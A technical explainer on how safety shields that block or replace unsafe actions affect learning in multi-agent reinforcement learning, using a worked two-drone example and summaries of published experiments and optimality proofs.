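# How shield interventions distort learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning

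## What does a shield do while a team of agents is learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, such as robots on a warehouse floor or cars at a junction. Early in training, the agents act almost at random, and in a physical system a random action can wreck the machine.

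A shield is a monitor that checks agents' actions against a safety rule and blocks or replaces those that would break it, both during and after training. Control engineers call this a "safety filter" or "run time assurance". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed the idea for a single learner in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, and ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) extended it to teams in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In a team, replacing one agent's action also changes the rewards its teammates learn from.

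### The game the agents play

The usual model of a team of learners is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Farina (2024), in *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, credits it to Shapley, who devised it as a generalization of the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent in an environment that changes step by step. A Markov game consists of:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a set of states $S$;
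- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A^i$. A joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ is one choice from every agent;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take joint action $a$;
- for each agent, a reward function $R^i(s, a, s')$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At every step the agents choose actions simultaneously. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, so an agent can take the same action twice in the same state and get very different results.

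Agent $i$'s policy $\pi^i$ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the agent tries to learn a policy with a high expected return. The Q-value $Q^i(s, a)$ is the return agent $i$ can expect if the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and all agents follow their policies from then on. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes a harder setting, in which each agent sees only part of the state and the whole team receives one shared reward. In that setting, the agent's history of observations takes the place of the state.

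This invented example illustrates the definitions with simple numbers. Two delivery drones, A and B, reach a gap at the same moment from opposite sides, and the gap fits only one drone. Each chooses GO or WAIT. A drone that passes earns 10, and a drone that waits while the other passes earns 4. If both wait, each earns 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −100. In every cell below, A's payoff comes first.

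| Without a shield | B: GO | B: WAIT |
|---|---|---|
| **A: GO** | −100, −100 | 10, 4 |
| **A: WAIT** | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |

The encounter has one state and lasts one step, so the return equals the reward, and the Q-value of a joint action is its entry in the table.

### How the agents learn

An independent learner learns from its own actions and rewards and treats its teammates as part of the environment, so it can use any single-agent algorithm. In independent Q-learning, drone A keeps one estimate for GO and one for WAIT, and after each encounter it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it received. But A's environment includes B, which is also learning, so the average rewards for A's actions change as B's behaviour changes. If B goes with probability $p$, GO earns A an average of $10(1-p) - 100p$ and WAIT earns an average of $4p$. When B goes half the time,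 GO averages −45 and WAIT averages 2. When B goes only one time in a hundred, GO averages 8.9 and WAIT averages 0.04, although the gap itself is the same. This is called non-stationarity. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it can cause instability, oscillation and failure to converge, though independent learning works in practice on simple cooperative tasks.

A centralized critic is a value estimate, used only in training, that takes the actions of all agents as input. It estimates $Q^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$, so for drone A it would have separate values for (GO, GO) and (GO, WAIT), which an independent learner blends. Each agent's policy still works from that agent's own observations, so developers can discard the critic after training. MADDPG, an example given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairs such critics with a separate policy for each agent. Sources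 disagree about how much the critic helps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* credits it with resolving non-stationarity during training. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a proof that in theory it does not improve cooperation over separate critics, though the values themselves may be easier to learn.

An on-policy algorithm evaluates and improves the same policy that generates its data. An off-policy algorithm can improve one policy, the target policy, with data generated by another, the behaviour policy. It usually learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that mixes data from many earlier versions of the policy (*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Training an on-policy method on such a buffer usually introduces a bias (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Off-policy data may even come from conventional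 controllers that do not learn, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). A shield is typically such a controller, and whenever it steps in, the environment receives the shield's action instead of the policy's.

### The shield as a function

Write $a$ for the proposed joint action, the one the agents' policies chose, and $\bar a$ for the executed joint action, the one that reaches the environment. A joint shield, which judges all the agents' actions together, is then a function

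$$\bar a = \sigma(s, a).$$

If $a$ is safe in state $s$, the shield passes it on and $\bar a = a$. Otherwise it returns some safe joint action, and the step counts as an override. Some safety rules depend on the past ("once open, the valve stays open for three seconds"), and for these $s$ must include the shield's memory as well as the state of the environment.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also say that the function should change a joint action only if that action violates the safety rule, and should then change as few agents' actions as possible. They illustrate this with two agents on a grid map, each of which can move left, move right or stay. Each earns 10 for reaching either of two goal cells and −1 for a collision. When the agents are next to each other and propose (stay, left), which would make the second agent hit the first, the shield executes (stay, stay), changing only the second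 agent's action.

### Where the shield comes from

Developers compute the function before training starts, from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. They combine the rule and the model into a two-player game. One player controls the environment and tries to cause a violation using any move the model allows. The other chooses the agent's actions.

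*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to solve such a game by working backwards. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states, such as collisions. It then marks every state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every state the action might lead to lies in that region.

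Working backwards lets the shield act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second while the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and any valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94, three seconds at the maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. An overflow alarm at 99 litres would come too late, because by then the valve may have to stay open.

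The shield's model can be crude as long as it errs on the side of caution. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a model for a drone's shield can leave out temperature and even the drone's destination, since neither affects whether it hits a building. The learner still has to find out everything about the task that the model omits. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield may be able to verify only some of the safe actions as safe. The ideal is a least-restrictive shield, also called a perfect filter, which blocks every action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed, and no others. Leaving a hazard out of the model is worse than being too cautious, because the shield then offers no protection against it.

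Demanding zero risk can also be too strict, for instance when wind might always push a drone sideways. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk of a later violation stays under a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on one simulated drone delivering a package past buildings, with a 5% chance at each cell that the wind would displace it. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than it did with no shield or with a zero-risk shield, which made it take a longer route.

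### Removing an action or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield removes the unsafe actions and the agent picks from those that remain. In post-posed shielding, the agent picks freely and the shield replaces an unsafe pick with a safe one. Newer work tends to call these methods pre-shielding (or action masking) and post-shielding.

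Removal leaves the decision with the learner, and the proposed and executed actions never differ. It requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that such masked versions exist for several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. Replacement works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. The agent need not know that the shield exists. However, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that replacement may bias the learning signal on the steps where the shield corrects an action.

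A shield that replaces a blocked action can substitute a fixed fallback such as braking, a random safe action, the safe action closest to the one proposed, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In their 15-by-9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path.

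Krasowski and colleagues compared the approaches on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor. All the approaches kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. But both tasks involve a single agent, so whether an action is safe doesn't depend on what other agents choose at the same time.

With a team, it matters whether a shield removes unsafe actions or replaces them, because GO is unsafe only when both drones choose it. To make removal work, a designer could have one central program choose for both drones from a list of safe pairs, but then the drones no longer decide separately. The designer could instead remove GO from B's list in advance, but that would also rule out (WAIT, GO), a safe way through the gap. A shield that replaces actions can wait for both proposals and intervene only when they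 clash.

### One training step at the gap

The drones' shield replaces actions in this way, turning (GO, GO) into (GO, WAIT) and leaving the other three joint actions unchanged. Replacing (GO, GO) with (WAIT, GO) would be just as safe and also change only one action, so the shield needs a tie-break rule. Here the rule is that B yields.

Early in training, when both drones still act largely at random, a step can run like this:

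1. Both drones observe the state: two drones, one gap.
2. Each policy produces a proposed action. Both happen to be GO.
3. The shield receives the pair (GO, GO), which leads to a collision, and returns (GO, WAIT).
4. The environment receives the executed pair. A flies through and B hovers.
5. The environment pays out for what happened: 10 to A and 4 to B. Some designs add a negative reward for any agent whose action the shield changed. The drones' shield does not.
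6. Each learner updates its estimates or its policy from the step.

A's update is straightforward because A proposed GO, executed GO and received 10. B proposed GO but executed WAIT, and received a single reward of 4. The designer has to choose which of B's two actions to credit with that reward, and published methods differ on this choice.

From the drones' side, the shield might as well be part of the gap. Counting it as part of the environment gives a new Markov game, the filtered game, in which the agents' moves are their proposals and the rewards and transitions follow from the executed actions: $\tilde R^i(s, a, s') = R^i(s, \sigma(s, a), s')$ and $\tilde P(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \sigma(s, a))$. For the drones the payoffs become:

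| With the shield | B proposes GO | B proposes WAIT |
|---|---|---|
| **A proposes GO** | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| **A proposes WAIT** | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one of the four cells, unlike the others, the shield changed only B's action, yet A's payoff changed too, from −100 to 10.

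## How does overriding one agent change what its teammates experience?

An independent learner such as drone A sees only its own proposals and the rewards that follow, not the filtered game's payoff table. Over many encounters, its estimate for GO settles near the average of the two payoffs in the GO row, weighted by how often B chooses each action. The shield changes the payoffs being averaged.

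### The filtered game from one agent's side

In the filtered game, the next state and rewards depend on the executed joint action, as in the training loop of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues.

Now take one agent, $i$. Write $a^{-i}$ for the actions its teammates propose and $\pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that they propose them, which is the product of the teammates' individual policies. Averaging over the teammates gives the environment that agent $i$ learns in:

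$$\tilde P^i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, \bar a), \qquad \tilde r^i(s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, r^i(s, \bar a).$$

Here $\bar a = \sigma(s, a^i, a^{-i})$, and $r^i(s, \bar a)$ is agent $i$'s expected reward when the environment receives $\bar a$. Without a shield the same formulas hold with $\bar a = a$. Subtracting one version from the other cancels every term in which the proposals are safe together, which leaves

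$$\tilde r^i(s, a^i) - r^i(s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i} \in U} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\,\big[r^i(s, \bar a) - r^i(s, a)\big],$$

where $U$ contains the teammates' proposals that are unsafe in combination with $a^i$. So the shield shifts an agent's average reward by the chance of an override times the average change in reward when one happens. It makes no difference to the formula whose action the shield changed.

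Let $q$ be the probability that B proposes GO. When A proposes GO, the shield overrides B with probability $q$, which changes A's reward from −100 to 10. This raises A's average reward for GO by $110q$, from $10 - 110q$ to 10. At $q = 0.5$, the average rises from −45 to 10, although the shield never changes A's own action. A's WAIT cannot cause a collision, so its average reward stays at $4q$.

Let $p$ be the chance that A proposes GO. Without a shield, B's average reward for proposing GO would be $10 - 110p$. With the shield, B flies when A waits and hovers when A goes, so the average is $10(1-p) + 4p = 10 - 6p$. B's average reward for WAIT is $4p$ with or without the shield.

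| Average reward for | Teammate proposes GO half the time | Teammate always proposes GO |
|---|---|---|
| GO, either drone, no shield | −45 | −100 |
| GO, drone A, with shield | 10 | 10 |
| GO, drone B, with shield | 7 | 4 |
| WAIT, either drone, with or without shield | 2 | 4 |

The encounter at the gap lasts one step. In a longer game the value of an action also includes what comes afterwards:

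$$\tilde Q^i(s, a^i) = \tilde r^i(s, a^i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P^i(s' \mid s, a^i)\, \tilde V^i(s'),$$

where $\tilde V^i(s')$ is the return agent $i$ can expect from the next state on. An override therefore also changes where everybody starts the next step. The grid map of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues is a corridor of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange one in cell 4. Suppose blue proposes right and orange proposes left. Stopping only one of them would not help, because the other would run into it. If the shield must change as few actions as possible, it has to turn one agent round, so that both move left or both move right. An agent that proposed a step towards cell 6 can thus find itself a cell closer to cell 1.

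### Where the two drones settle

A always receives a reward of 10 for GO and never more than 4 for WAIT, so it learns to propose GO whatever B does.

B receives a reward of either 10 or 4 for every GO and either 4 or 0 for every WAIT. Once the starting values have worn off, B's estimate for WAIT therefore cannot exceed its estimate for GO. If A proposes GO with probability $p$, B's average reward is higher for GO than for WAIT by $(10 - 6p) - 4p = 10(1-p)$, which is positive as long as A sometimes proposes WAIT. Q-learners usually keep taking a few random actions to explore. If each drone acts at random 5% of the time, A still proposes WAIT in 2.5% of encounters, and B's average reward for GO remains 0.25 higher. Both drones settle on proposing GO, and the shield then intervenes in about 95% of encounters.

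That lead is small, and with a different kind of learner B may never learn to propose GO every time. Policy-gradient methods change a policy gradually, and the change is faster when one action has a larger lead over another. B's lead shrinks as A improves, so B learns more slowly. In the replicator equation, a standard idealised model of learning in games, the log-odds of an action grow at a rate equal to its lead. If both drones start with a probability of one half of proposing GO, A's probability goes to 1 under this equation, while B's stops near 0.71.

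Without the shield, GO beats WAIT for either drone only if the other proposes GO with probability $q$ below about 9% ($10 - 110q > 4q$), so both first learn to wait. One of them then has to discover that the gap is free while the other keeps yielding. With the shield, A flies through and B hovers. This is also one of the two best outcomes in the original table, but B's policy never chooses to yield.

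### Several proposals, one outcome

In the filtered game, rewards and transitions depend on the proposals only through the executed joint action $\sigma(s, a)$, so any two joint proposals that the shield maps to the same action have the same value for every agent. When the agents are side by side in the corridor, three of the nine joint proposals are unsafe, so only six joint actions reach the environment.

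At the gap, the shield changes (GO, GO) to (GO, WAIT) and leaves (GO, WAIT) unchanged. When A goes, B waits and earns 4 whichever action it proposes, so GO's advantage over WAIT for B vanishes as $p$ approaches 1.

A also loses information about B. Without a shield, A's average reward for GO, $10 - 110q$, falls steeply as B goes more often. An independent learner has no other source of information about its teammate, and a few collisions are enough for A to learn that B does not yield. Under the shield, A earns 10 whether or not B meant to yield, so A's experience of GO contains no information about $q$. When A proposes GO, a centralized critic that took the proposals as input would have to learn the same values, 10 for A and 4 for B, whether B proposed to go or to yield.

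A shield for a single agent also hides differences between actions. If it replaces both "accelerate" and "swerve" with "brake", the learner cannot tell the first two apart in that state. But those are the learner's own actions. In a team, shielding can also leave an agent unable to tell from its experience whether a teammate is cooperative or reckless.

### One agent's proposal can decide another's override

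In an ordinary Markov game, the agents choose at the same time, so B's action cannot depend on what A has just chosen. A joint shield breaks this independence because it computes B's executed action from both proposals. If A proposes GO, A flies and the shield grounds B. If A proposes WAIT, B flies with probability $q$.

In a log of executed actions, B would look like a drone that watches A and gives way. Some learning algorithms use such observations. In MADDPG, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe it, each agent trains models of the other agents' policies from their observed actions. If those are the executed actions, a model of B will learn the shield's behaviour as part of B's policy.

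The corridor shows the same dependence from the overridden agent's side. Orange, in cell 4, proposes left. If blue also proposes left, both move. If blue proposes to stay, the shield makes orange stay. If blue proposes right, the shield must turn one of them around. Orange proposes the same action each time, but the action it ends up taking depends on what blue proposes.

With more agents, the effect can spread. If a third agent in cell 5 also proposes left, then when blue stays, orange has to stay, and so does the third agent. One proposal from blue therefore causes two overrides, the second to an agent two cells away. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues allow for this case in their factored shields, a set of smaller shields that each cover one part of the map. Under these shields, an agent behind orange may not enter cell 4 until orange has left it.

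Per-agent shields remove this effect within a single step. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a game in which two opponents race to reach each other's touchdown line without colliding, falling or leaving the field. Their filtered game has the same form as the drones', but each player $i$ has a separate filter $\phi^i(s, a^i)$ that takes only the state and that player's own action:

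$$P_\phi(\cdot \mid s, a^1, a^2) = P(\cdot \mid s, \phi^1(s, a^1), \phi^2(s, a^2)).$$

The players' rewards depend only on the state, so the filters change the transitions but not the reward function. A filter treats an action as safe only if it keeps the player safe against every action the opponent could take, so the opponent's current proposal cannot trigger an override. The opponent's earlier moves can, because once it has come close, the filter may reject actions it would have allowed a moment before.

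Two filters that each apply the worst-case rule would hold both drones back at the gap every time, because GO is unsafe for either drone if the other might go. All four cells of the table would then be 0, 0.

### A fixed shield in a changing game

Teammates that learn at the same time make each other's environments non-stationary, even without a shield. In the averaged formulas, only $\pi^{-i}$ changes during training, while the functions $P$, $R^i$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed. If the teammates stopped learning, agent $i$ would face a fixed environment with or without a shield. A shield therefore causes no drift by itself, but it can strengthen or weaken the effect of the teammates' learning on an agent's values.

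At the gap, the shield mostly makes each agent's value for GO less sensitive to changes in its teammate's behavior. As A goes from proposing GO half the time to always proposing it, B's value for GO falls by 55 points without a shield, from −45 to −100, but by only 3 points with the shield, from 7 to 4. If B makes the same change, A's value for GO also falls by 55 points without a shield, but stays the same with it.

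ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest something similar about their results. They tested CQ-learning, in which agents act independently except where they detect conflicts, on four grid maps with two agents each. With a joint shield, it earned a higher average reward on three maps. One reason they offer is that the shield removes unsafe actions that may destabilize learning. The largest gain, from about 30 to 74, came on a map where independent Q-learning without a shield reached 77 and had no collisions, so part of that gain may reflect trouble CQ-learning had with the map. Their agents also received a penalty for each override, which makes it hard to attribute the gains to the calmer environment alone.

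The 3-point fall that remains for B is a kind of drift that the unshielded game does not have. Without a shield, GO always means flying, and only the consequences of flying vary. With the shield, B's proposal of GO leads to flying with probability $1 - p$, which is half the time at first and almost never once A has learned. An early record in B's replay buffer, "proposed GO, earned 10", is then out of date, because the same proposal almost always gets overridden.

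A shield can also introduce drift where there was none. Suppose the gap is wide enough for two drones and each earns 10 for flying through, even when both go at once, but a safety rule not reflected in the reward requires more distance between them than the gap allows. Without a shield, B's GO is worth 10 whatever A does. With the same shield as before, it is worth $10 - 6p$, which falls as A learns. At the narrow gap, the shield reduced drift by removing the −100 from B's average. When unsafe joint actions carry no such loss, the shield only adds drift, because its override rate changes as A learns.

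The rate of overrides can rise or fall as the agents learn. At the narrow gap, the shield steps in with probability $pq$, which starts at 0.25 and climbs towards 1 because B earns 4 whether the shield overrides it or it proposes WAIT itself. In the touchdown game, an override can spoil an attack, and Wu and colleagues report that policies trained inside the filtered game learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, even without an extra penalty for them.

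Wu and colleagues' evidence for this comes from four kinds of baseline trained without the filter, using standard safe-learning methods such as a penalty for each violation. They switched the filter on only for the matches. In the symmetric game, this raised the share of matches without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed well below the 76.5% win rate of policies trained with the filter. In a version with one attacker and one defender, the best baseline's win rate dropped from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues explain that the baselines keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervenes often and interferes with the task. Win rates are only indirect evidence about override rates, but they are consistent with this explanation.

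They countered ordinary drift in a standard way, by keeping a pool of earlier policies and, with a probability of 35%, matching a learner against one of them instead of the current opponent. This works in a filtered game for the same reason as in any other, since the old policies bring back their old proposals and, with them, the overrides those proposals caused.

### Teams with only some agents shielded

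The calculations predict that a shield on one agent will change what an unshielded teammate learns, but researchers have measured little of this directly. The closest experiments are in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024).

Their shields differ from the drones' shield in two ways. First, each agent has its own shield, which adjusts the policy before the agent picks an action. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and one is certainly safe while the other has a 20% chance of being safe, the shielded probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6. Second, "safe" can mean following any rule the designer chooses, including a social norm.

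One of their test games is the stag hunt. Two agents each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both do it, and hunting a hare, which gives a smaller reward but needs no partner. In their version, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 60% of the time. Unshielded learners ended up hunting hares and received a reward of 2 per step. When both had a shield that ruled out the hare, they hunted the stag together and received 4. On the averaged view, one shield should be enough, because it raises one agent's probability of hunting the stag to 100%, which makes the stag the better choice for the other.

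An earlier version of the paper tested a harder form of this. Two agents moved on a 5-by-5 grid with one stag and two plants. Each agent earned 10 for a joint hunt, lost 2 for a solo attempt and earned 2 for a plant. Only one agent had a shield, which steered it towards the stag, made it wait there for its partner and then made it hunt. Compared with two unshielded agents, this pair harvested fewer plants and caught significantly more stags. It also made more failed solo attempts, and the penalties offset the gain, so total reward was about the same. Two shielded agents did better on both counts.

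Chatterji and Acar conclude that shielding one agent is enough to get some cooperation from the other, and they suggest that a more predictable partner makes the environment less non-stationary. A successful hunt requires the unshielded agent to be on the stag at the right moment, so the number of catches is some evidence of how it behaves. But because the shielded agent now waits beside the stag, some of the extra catches could come from the other agent wandering in as it did before. They also note that the unshielded agent tended to be far less safe than the shielded one, by the shield's measure. Their results are averaged over three training runs of 500 episodes, and none of the learners appeared to have converged.

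The effect was much larger when the two agents shared all their network parameters, though it varied a lot from run to run. Parameter sharing works through a different mechanism, because updates from the shielded agent's experience change the unshielded agent's policy directly, even if its environment stays the same. Sharing only the critic made no major difference. The current version of the paper extends the test to five agents and varies the number shielded from none to all. Cooperation rises with the number of shielded agents, and rises more when the agents share parameters. Most of these results are group totals, so they don't separate what the unshielded agents did from what the shields made the others do.

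These experiments are relevant to the simpler case in which a shield makes one teammate behave differently and the others adapt. None of them involves a joint shield, so they cannot show what happens to an agent whose own proposed action triggers a teammate's override.

Wu and colleagues also measured an unfiltered player, a human who played ten rounds in each role against their filtered robot and against four robots without a filter. When the robot attacked, the human's peak speed averaged 2.14 metres per second against the filtered robot and between 0.74 and 1.86 against the others. When the robot defended, the averages were 2.40 against the filtered robot and between 1.10 and 2.07 against the others. The human evidently had to move faster against the filtered robot, but the robots also had different policies, and a better attacker would have had the same effect without a filter.

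## Does a shield change the best behaviour a team can learn?

Besides changing what agents experience, a shield might lower the best return they could reach with any amount of training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common belief, cites four earlier papers for it and argues that it is mistaken. Its proof covers a single learner, and Wu and colleagues have since extended it to two opposing learners.

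### Where the belief comes from

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) covers shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a car can swerve hard left, which is worth 10 but unsafe. The nearest safe action is a gentle left, worth 2. Moving right is also safe and worth 6. A learner that ignores the shield when choosing its best action proposes the hard left, the shield changes it to a gentle left, and the car gets a reward of 2 instead of 6. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest Q-value, which here is moving right.

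Oh and colleagues mention a related complaint from control engineering. A controller that ignores its shield may keep proposing the same unsafe action and being overridden, which makes the system oscillate ("chatter").

In both cases the policy does not account for the shield. If the car trains with the shield on and credits each reward to the action it proposed, it learns that a hard left earns a reward of 2, and it learns to move right.

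### One learner and a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues turn this into a theorem. In their setting, the agent must avoid certain failure states with probability 1. An action counts as safe if it can lead only to states in the winning region, from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter $\phi(s, a)$ then meets two conditions:

- whatever the agent proposes, the executed action is safe;
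- if the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that such a filter exists, that training episodes start inside the winning region, that rewards are bounded, and that the rewards, the transitions and the filter do not change over time.

The proof compares two equations. The best achievable value in the filtered problem satisfies

$$\tilde V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big\{ r(s, \phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V^*(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}.$$

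The first condition guarantees that $\phi(s,a)$ is always safe, and the second that $\phi(s,a)=a$ whenever $a$ is safe, so the values of $\phi(s,a)$ over all actions $a$ are exactly the safe actions. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions, and the equation becomes the one for the best safe policy without a filter. Because of discounting, that equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

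A policy's return in the filtered problem is the return from the actions the filter executes. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered problem is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, as long as the filter stays on.

A safety rule can still lower the reward a team can earn. At the wide gap, where each drone could earn 10 by flying through together, the distance rule lowers the best total from 20 to 14. But this reduction applies to any team that obeys the rule, with or without a shield.

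Under the same theorem, an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions hold there, such as trying every action often enough. The theorem doesn't cover how fast the algorithm converges, and the conditions rarely hold for neural networks with continuous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best return is the same whether designers treat the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. But learning can still stall, because the unsafe actions that a shield maps to one safe action all share its value, and a learner that follows the slope of its value estimate has no slope to follow among them. In the paper's quadrotor example, the policy still proposed unsafe actions after 50 updates, and the shield's corrections did not lead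 to the best safe action.

### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall.

Exact methods for computing a perfect filter stop working beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and the car observes 40 or 72 numbers, depending on the task. So the researchers trained a fallback policy that keeps the car safe and used it to build two approximate shields. The rollout-based shield simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes safely to a near stop. The value-based shield uses a learned estimate of how safe the car is, which is less reliable than the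 simulation.

They trained soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, with each shield and without one, ending the episode at any violation. A fourth learner used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

With the rollout-based shield, the car committed no violations in any run. With the value-based shield, it committed some, but fewer than with either unshielded method. On Goal, both shielded learners ended up matching unshielded soft actor-critic, and CPO needed much longer training to catch up. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based shield learned fastest and earned the most reward. Oh and colleagues think this is because an unshielded car hits the wall when it chases speed, and the shield prevents these wasted attempts.

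The results agree with the theorem but test it only weakly, because nobody knows the best safe return in either task and the comparison is only with other learners. The comparison also slightly favours the value-based shield, since the researchers tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. On Circle the two shields led to different returns, so the choice of approximate shield can matter.

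### Two opponents, each with a shield

In a game, the best policy for one player depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for "best" is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. At the gap without a shield, (GO, WAIT) and (WAIT, GO) are both equilibria.

Wu and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player that breaks a safety rule loses at once, and if both break one at the same time, a fixed rule decides who is to blame. Each player has its own perfect filter, designed for the worst the opponent could do. Under these assumptions, they prove that if two policies form an equilibrium of the filtered game, those policies with their filters applied form an equilibrium of the original game with both players restricted to safe policies.

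Their argument is short. Write $\phi^i \circ \pi^i$ for the behaviour that results when player $i$'s filter acts on proposals from policy $\pi^i$, $J^1$ for player 1's expected return in the original game and $\tilde J^1$ for its return in the filtered game. Let $(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be an equilibrium of the filtered game, and suppose player 1 considers switching to some other safe policy $\mu$. Then

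$$J^1(\mu,\, \phi^2 \circ \pi^2) = \tilde J^1(\mu, \pi^2) \le \tilde J^1(\pi^1, \pi^2) = J^1(\phi^1 \circ \pi^1,\, \phi^2 \circ \pi^2).$$

The first equality holds because player 1's filter does not change $\mu$ and player 2's filter acts as before. The inequality holds because $(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is an equilibrium. So player 1 gains nothing by switching, and the same argument works for player 2.

In a zero-sum game, such a policy is also non-exploitable, meaning that no safe opponent can push the player's expected payoff below what the player could guarantee itself. The theorem does not cover opponents that ignore the safety rules.

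### The touchdown experiments

Wu and colleagues tested this in their touchdown game, simulated on a field of 5.2 by 3.0 metres. The first robot to reach the other's line earns 1 and its opponent loses 1. If they collide, the robot that was closing in faster is judged at fault and loses.

They first trained the shield by pitting a fallback policy against an adversary that tried to make it fail, then trained the playing policies with the shield on, using independent proximal policy optimization. Of the four baselines trained without the shield, one ended the episode at a violation, one paid a penalty for each violation, and two (CPO and PPO-Lagrangian) tried to keep expected violations within a budget. Each baseline entered the tournament twice, once with the shield and once without. Every method had five training runs and played 31,200 games in each version of the game.

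The table shows percentages of matches. For the baselines, the first number is without the shield and the second with it.

| Training method | Symmetric game: won | Symmetric game: no violation | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in training and matches | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
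| Violation penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

In the symmetric game, adding the shield after training made every baseline safer but hardly changed how often it won. When one robot attacked and the other defended, three of the four baselines won fewer matches with the shield. These policies had never learned to take the shield into account.

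It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this mismatch. All four baselines also trained under some pressure to avoid violations, which Wu and colleagues say often made them too timid or too predictable. The tournament did not include a policy trained only to win and then given a shield.

The researchers estimated how exploitable each method was from its worst match-up in the tournament. The shield-trained policies lost to their strongest opponent by a net 0.11 (losses minus wins, as a share of matches), while the baselines lost to theirs by 0.54 to 0.75. Some of the opponents had no shield, so the policies also held up against reckless play, which the theorem does not cover. But 0.11 is only a lower bound on exploitability, since an opponent trained specifically to beat these policies might do better.

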